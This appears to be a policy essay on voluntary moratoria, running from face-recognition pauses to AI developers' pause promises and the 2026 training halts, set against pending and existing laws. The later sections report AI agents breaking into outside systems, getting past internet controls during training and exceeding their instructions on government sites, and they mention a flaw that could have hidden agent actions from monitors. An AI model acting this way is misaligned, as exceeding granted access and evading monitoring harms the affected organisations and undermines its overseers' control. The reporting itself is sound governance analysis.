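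Government agencies now also supply the technology themselves. The Department of Homeland Security has planned to give some local police the face recognition app that its immigration agents use, according to Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that the FBI has begun five new projects that use suggested face matches to generate leads, four of which are already in use. The Justice Department has put its final policy on face recognition on hold, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

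The pauses probably changed police work very little, because a determined department could buy the technology elsewhere, as Smith had predicted. Washington County's deputies did stop using Rekognition, and the pauses may have kept some small departments from trying a cheap cloud service that they could have set up in an afternoon, but nobody has measured that effect.

Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, said in June 2019 that it would not put face matching on them, after its ethics board advised against it. Unlike Amazon, Axon was giving up something close to the centre of its business. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The company called this research rather than a product launch and said that the technology had become more accurate. American lawmakers had lost interest by then, so Axon's return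 is consistent with the idea that moratoria depend on the threat of legislation, but better accuracy or greater demand would explain it equally well.

### Meta's shutdown and return

Meta used face recognition to suggest the names of people in Facebook photographs, but never sold it to the police. In November 2021 the company shut the system down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Its stated reasons were that society had many concerns about the technology and that regulators had not yet set clear rules.

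Existing laws had more force than any pending bill. Before the shutdown, Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois biometric law, which later restrained Clearview. Texas sued Meta under its own law three months after the shutdown and won a $1.4 billion settlement in July 2024. The shutdown was therefore partly a way to limit liability, an incentive that remains even if lawmakers abandon a pending bill.

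Meta brought face recognition back in October 2024, at first to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people locked out of their accounts. These uses are narrower than the old one, and the company said it would delete the face data after each comparison. The Illinois and Texas laws remained in force, so Meta had found a use that it thought they allowed. The change of administration in January 2025 came too late to have caused the return, though Meta may have expected a change.

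In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses so that wearers could identify people they met. According to the newspaper, an internal document from 2025 described the political situation as a good time to launch because the civil society groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns. The document is unusually direct evidence that a company planned its return to face recognition for a time when opposition would be weak. But the expected opposition was from campaigners, not legislators, so the document fits the reputation explanation better than the threat of a law.

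## AI developers' pause promises and the prospect of law, 2023 to February 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up a product they could already sell. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have mostly promised to stop training or releasing models if a stated danger appears or a stated safeguard is missing. A company gives up little when it makes such a conditional promise, and it can loosen the promise before the danger appears. As a result, up to February 2026 outsiders had hardly any halts to observe and could mostly only follow what happened to the promises.

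AI developers' promises to pause became firmer and then weaker, and the prospect of a binding US law rose and fell over roughly the same years.

| Date | Developers' promises | Prospect of law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | seven companies accept eight commitments at the White House | the White House announces work on an executive order and on legislation |
| September–October 2023 | eight more companies sign; Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | President Biden's executive order makes developers of the largest models report their safety tests |
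| May 2024 | sixteen companies promise in Seoul not to build or release models whose risks they can't contain | SB 1047, an AI safety bill, advances in California |
| September–October 2024 | Anthropic widens the exception to its promise | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January–April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival does without them | President Trump repeals Biden's order |
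| May–December 2025 | Anthropic applies its next level of safeguards | the House votes to bar states from enforcing AI laws, the Senate refuses, and Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state laws |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | no federal safety law is close to passing |

AI models also became far more capable and valuable in these years, and more companies learned to build them. Any of these changes could have led developers to weaken their promises, so the timing alone can't show that the fading prospect of legislation was the cause.

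### Commitments that were to last until a law arrived

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments negotiated with the Biden administration, none of them a promise to pause. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangers, to protect the models from theft, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do.

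The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Like Microsoft's refusal to sell face recognition to the police, these promises were to end when a law passed and, at least on paper, would continue indefinitely if none did.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The same announcement said that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House said the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action" (*Biden-Harris Administration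 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

So officials openly told the companies that rules were coming whether or not they signed, and did not offer to hold off in return. The companies may still have hoped to influence the rules by showing what they could accept, as the Irish insurers did with their code. But nothing in the commitments suggests that the companies expected signing to forestall a law.

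### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Fortune (2023) noted on the day the commitments were announced that they didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do some of the auditing from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

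The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but many companies earned those points only because they made no products that generate either.

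These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

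The study is also weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already a better fit with the first group's ordinary business.

The cut-off date matters for the common view because it fell three weeks before Trump repealed Biden's executive order, so the scores describe the companies while they still faced a federal threat. Even then, they could show public evidence of keeping only about half of their promises. Nobody has repeated the scoring with evidence from after the repeal, so the scores can't show whether the companies' performance got worse.

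### Anthropic's original promise

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further than the White House commitments by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause under stated conditions. It was the first company to publish a policy of this type.

The policy used "if-then" rules. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place against misuse and theft, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next step up. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more.

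In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Scaling here means training larger and more capable models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this sentence and an exchange about it. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the policy.

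There was a narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that in 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it.

The promise did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its newest models fell short of the ASL-3 threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Trump had repealed the executive order in January, and in May the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Anthropic therefore kept the promise while the threat of legislation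 was falling. But it could do so without a pause, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable.

### The Seoul commitments and wider exceptions

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each was to say what level of risk from its models it would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. This was the closest the industry as a whole had come to a conditional moratorium. However, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them.

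SB 1047, a bill before the California legislature in the summer of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them for penalties. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

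Sixteen days later Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, with a much wider exception. The company might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in a way that seriously endangered the world. The exception no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic very probably wrote most of the new version while the bill was still alive, because the revision needed more than two weeks' work, although the timing makes it look like a response to the veto. If so, the company loosened its promise when the threat of a state law was near its height, contrary to the common view.

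Anthropic promised that if it used the wider exception, it would publicly admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. A company that was restraining itself to avoid regulation would hardly have promised to lobby for it as soon as the restraint failed.

OpenAI added a similar clause when it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

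Federal policy had changed by then. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had been the strongest federal measure, but it required reports, not pauses. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. With no federal safety law in place, this would have removed the threat of legislation at both levels. The Senate struck that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

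### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause before the promise had required it to do so. It hadn't broken the promise, since it had never trained a model for which, by its own account, it lacked the required safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Under the industry list, developers should make a "strong argument" at each threshold that their models won't cause a catastrophe. For a model that could automate much of AI research, that argument would probably require security against theft by well-equipped states. Anthropic's own list for the same threshold is milder and consists of experimental security projects, logs of its critical development work, tests of how the model behaves, and published reports.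 The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list unilaterally.

It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and added two types of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals that are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. If that reasoning relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review the report only if a model could dramatically speed up top research teams and the published version leaves out important information.

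An appendix keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | to match or exceed the competitors' safety | yes, until it does |
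| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | a significant effort to match it | not necessarily |

Anthropic will consider a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The two promises to delay apply only to models that reach that level, and even then they don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says such a race is likely enough to prepare for, and it is the case in which people would most want a pause.

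The second row resembles the three-firm example, in which a firm should hold only if it is fairly sure that the others will. Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. With several serious competitors, some of them abroad, this condition will rarely be met. If each developer waits for proof about the rest, all can keep going even though each would prefer that everyone stopped.

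Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund treat the change as smaller than it first appears, since both versions ultimately depended on competitors. But the starting point matters when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because it would have kept the strong safeguards under the old policy and now keeps the weaker ones.

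### The dispute over the cause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for loosening its promise: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, there was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and the safeguards required at higher levels were very hard for one company to build alone. It also described government action on AI safety as slow and said federal discussion of it had little traction. Anthropic thus came close to stating directly that it loosened the promise because legislation had become less likely. No insurer or tobacco company made such a statement in public.

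Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a different account. Writing in his own name on the day of the release, he said that the company had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and that it made the change mainly to correct design flaws. He also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation had never been a core goal of such policies, which he helped to devise in 2023. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in presenting the change as a lesson learned.

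Karnofsky's account is more compatible with the announcement than it looks. He denies that the political climate triggered the rewrite, but not that it mattered. He wrote that things might be different if there were broad political will to slow AI down, and that a company pausing alone in the present climate would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also wrote that the prospects for strict regulation peaked in 2023, when the first company policies of this kind appeared, and that he began pushing for the new version in February 2025. According to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, staff could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025, the month of Trump's repeal. The timing suggests a link to the repeal, but Karnofsky also joined the company full-time that month, which explains the date at least as well.

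Hubinger gave the most direct account of how the policies depended on law. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, answering a critic who had quoted his 2023 remarks against him, he wrote that the policies' purpose had always relied heavily on their becoming regulation, that this had become extremely unlikely, and that Anthropic was therefore relying on transparency instead. He had already defended such policies in 2023 as a step towards government rules. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called them a step towards effective regulation, and wrote that he had argued for voluntary versions where the likely alternative was less action.

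Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would look by 2026. Thomas listed changing political will, limited uptake by other companies, and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years ahead. So at least three employees besides Karnofsky cited weak government action as one cause, although they may have been repeating their employer's reasoning.

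#### Competition

Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

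Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of it and Google was far richer. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why a pause had become unattractive by 2026. By then more was at stake, because AI models had become much more useful and Anthropic was one of the leaders. The expectation that a rule would eventually bind everyone had also faded. A company that says it can't stop because its rivals won't is also assuming that no law will make them. Such a law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, so the competitive and political reasons are hard to separate.

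#### Unclear thresholds

Anthropic expected its tests to show when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a trial in which people did real laboratory work. That trial was inconclusive too, partly because such studies take so long that better models are released before they finish.

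A vague threshold also gives a company a reason to deceive itself. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to declare that models fell below the next threshold, because crossing it would have meant a pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, though. Williams and Freund take this problem seriously, and it is a good argument against attaching a severe penalty to a company's judgement about itself.

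Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a weaker argument for dropping the pause. A company that couldn't tell could have treated the model as dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025. The uncertainty undid the promise because Anthropic also wanted its pause to persuade others. It had planned to apply safeguards when a model reached a threshold, then use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to do the same. The evidence was strong enough for Anthropic to act as a precaution, but too weak to persuade a sceptical Congress.

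#### Safeguards that no company could build alone

The third reason is that protecting a model from the world's most capable spies may be impossible for now. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the higher levels on time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. He added that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years.

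Anthropic probably gave up its pause promise when it did mainly because keeping it was about to become much more burdensome. The promise had been manageable up to ASL-3, but the next step looked ruinous. British insurers and Amazon kept up their restraint for years because they lost little by it.

The argument is an odd justification, though, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had hoped the dangers would be clear to everyone by the time it reached the higher levels, and that it could then coordinate with governments on protections too difficult for one company. On that account, Anthropic made the promise expecting governments to share the burden, and dropped it once it concluded that they wouldn't do so in time.

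### A threat or a hope

All three reasons therefore trace back to the missing law, but Anthropic's stated motive differs from the one the common view assumes. Firms in the economists' models want to avoid a statute, whereas Anthropic said it wanted government rules, partly because they would bind its competitors. It loosened its promise because it had hoped for a law and no longer expected one. Both explanations predict that restraint will weaken as a law becomes less likely, so the dates fit them equally well. They differ in what they predict the company would have lobbied for in the meantime.

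Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. It gave SB 1047 cautious support after asking for changes, while OpenAI opposed the bill. But Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push much harder for it, though they grant that the political climate makes this difficult. Mowshowitz goes further and blames the company's leaders for rarely saying publicly how serious they think the situation is. A company that sincerely believes it needs a law to restrain its rivals should be campaigning loudly for one. Anthropic's quieter approach doesn't prove that it was insincere, since it could have judged that loud campaigning would fail.

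Some critics think the voluntary policies helped make a strict law less likely. In 2023 Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, feared that they would give policymakers a misleadingly positive impression. In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI governance, said that people had used Anthropic's commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider harder ones. Thomas replied that the aim had been to show that such rules worked, so that legislators would adopt them. Both could be right, because policies can have effects that nobody intended. The experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues suggest that even modest voluntary programmes can reduce the demand for regulation.

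Staff statements also made the promise look firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Thomas concedes that much of the 2023 text, and what many employees said about it at the time, suggested a firmer commitment than Anthropic turned out to have made, and he says he was among those who showed poor judgement. If officials believed the firmer version, they had less reason to legislate.

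Williams and Freund were not surprised that Anthropic dropped the promise, because they already thought it unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep. But they think breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and they expect less alarm when Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptable and then justifies releasing it anyway. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

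Parts of the policies did become law. Anthropic points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, much as its own policy did. Karnofsky argues that this is because legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them has tried. Companies already published such plans, but no frontier developer had yet paused for long over unready safeguards, so legislators had no such practice to copy.

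## What law stood behind the AI pauses of 2026

Frontier developers started to halt their own work within six months of Anthropic dropping its promise. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026, and Anthropic suspended some training and testing that summer. No law required these pauses, but members of Congress were drafting bills that would let officials order a halt. The pauses are therefore a test of whether AI developers hold back because of a legislative threat.

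### OpenAI stops twice

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer.

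On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level and that its new safeguards were strong enough for release. It had restarted the largest RL run four days earlier.

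The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. In *Pacing our model development*, the company's newsletter described it as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI still reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The second halt covered more than the first. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed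 the repair and retested its defences. It decided never to resume training the model involved. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different disclosure, made hours earlier, that OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

### Anthropic's partial halt

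On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using its riskier RL environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks.

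| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the Hugging Face break-in, then Astra's hacking ability | an agent in training got past internet controls | Claude models entered real systems during tests |
| What stopped | RL on models meant for release; the largest planned run | training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | outside cybersecurity tests; riskier RL environments |
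| Length | two weeks; largest run until 28 August | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | several weeks |
| Resumed? | yes, apart from some small experimental runs on 1 September | yes, on 1 October, except for the model involved | mostly, by 31 August |

In mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own halts, so some of the contrast came from what each company chose to call a pause.

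### The bills and the dates

Neither company cited a law or a bill as a reason for stopping. That proves little, since a company trying to prevent a law has no reason to admit it, but the dates don't suggest a threat of legislation either.

There was a threat of legislation. Two House members had published a draft bill on frontier models in June and introduced a revised version on 23 July. But the companies paused after specific failures and resumed once they had fixed them. OpenAI restarted its largest run at the end of August and the rest of its training on 1 October. Between those dates, reporters learned that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced development. The companies eased their restraint as the threat grew, which is the opposite of what the common view predicts.

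The companies may have expected legislators to forgive a halt that ended after repairs. If so, the threat of legislation explains at most why they made the repairs, and they had ample other reasons to make them. An agent that can escape from a test can also attack the company that built it, one of the risks Anthropic said it now had to plan for. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them that suffered a loss might sue. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

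Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the same conclusion. In April, before its models' break-ins became known and before either House bill existed, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that does this without a threat probably has sufficient reasons of its own to fix its training.

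The pauses were also short, so they provide limited evidence about longer ones. An eleven-day delay will rarely let a competitor take the market. Anthropic gave up its old promise when it expected that keeping it might mean stopping for years, and nothing in the summer of 2026 tested a halt of that length.

The September pause was also hard for outsiders to check, which would weaken any threat of a law. OpenAI had said publicly that it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had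 fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

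### Four statutes already on the books

The threat of a new law matters less if an existing law already penalises a developer for abandoning its restraint. Four existing laws might do this: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which includes ignoring the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its framework to pause under stated conditions and then carried on, California could penalise it for breaking the promise as well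 as for any lies about it.

A developer can avoid SB 53's penalty for violating its own framework by changing the framework first. The law lets it do so at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore delete a promise to pause one day, continue training the next, and tell the public a month later. The penalty for breaking the promise without changing the framework is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

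It also matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI justified its Astra delay under the Preparedness Framework, but it also publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers incident response and outside reporting and has a section on how the company updates it. If a company makes its boldest promises in a document that it doesn't treat as its legal framework, the duty to follow the framework may not cover them, although the rule against misleading statements might.

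SB 53 cannot require a pause. It requires reports of critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground.

New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of the text with rules closer to California's. The revised act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on such releases. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California generally allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Like California's SB 53, it relies on a plan that the developer writes and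 can change.

Less is certain about Illinois's law. The sponsors of the June House draft grouped the Illinois law with California's and New York's as frontier safety laws that a federal statute would "federalize". They said the resulting federal standards would cover transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Audits would make it harder for a developer to hide a breach of its own plan, but nothing in the sponsors' description would let Illinois stop a training run.

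The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the four. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding. No American law lets officials make a frontier developer's voluntary promises binding.

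A developer in Europe gains less by rewriting its safety plan, because the duty to reduce risk comes from the EU's AI Act. Companies that signed the Act's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to proceed only when they judge the risks acceptable. But they set the criteria themselves, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep Astra out of Europe, but it couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop training.

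| | Could it require a pause? | Could it punish a broken promise? | Can the developer amend the promise first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | no | yes, if the promise is in the framework: up to $1 million per violation | yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | no | yes, on similar terms: up to $3 million for repeat violations | yes |
| AI Act (EU) | it can remove a model from the EU market but can't stop training | yes, if the Commission has made the promise binding | only until then, and the duty to reduce risk remains |

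The Commission's powers began on 2 August, in the middle of the summer's pauses. The timing is probably a coincidence, since both companies had begun responding to the break-ins in July, and most of what they stopped was training on unreleased models.

### An accord and several bills

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by CityNews, the accord did not rule out future regulation but relied mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits. In June Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, which were voluntary for developers.

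Unlike the Biden administration in 2023, Trump did not tell the companies that rules were coming. He encouraged "self-policing" and, days before the signing, told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He therefore seems unlikely to penalize a developer that breaks the accord.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures.

| Measure | Main sponsors | What it could do to a developer |
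|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | suspend development, release or internal use of a model by emergency order |
| Senate draft | Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | block the release of a model judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
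| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat) | order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed text and is the bill most likely to become federal law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger companies. The emergency power would apply only if the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the bill keeps a similar definition, officials probably couldn't have used the emergency power to order either of OpenAI's pauses, because the break-ins by OpenAI's agents fell far short of that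 threshold.

The Senate draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan relays in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) that the negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September.

Sanders's bill comes closest to a compulsory moratorium. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. AI agents had already got into secured systems that summer. Depending on how the bill combines its criteria, it could cover models much closer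 to today's than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

The pauses seem to have helped supporters of legislation more than opponents. Ted Lieu's office published a news article that discussed OpenAI's new controls on Astra alongside his Kill Switch Act. The biologists' 1974 moratorium had a similar effect.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A September poll had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

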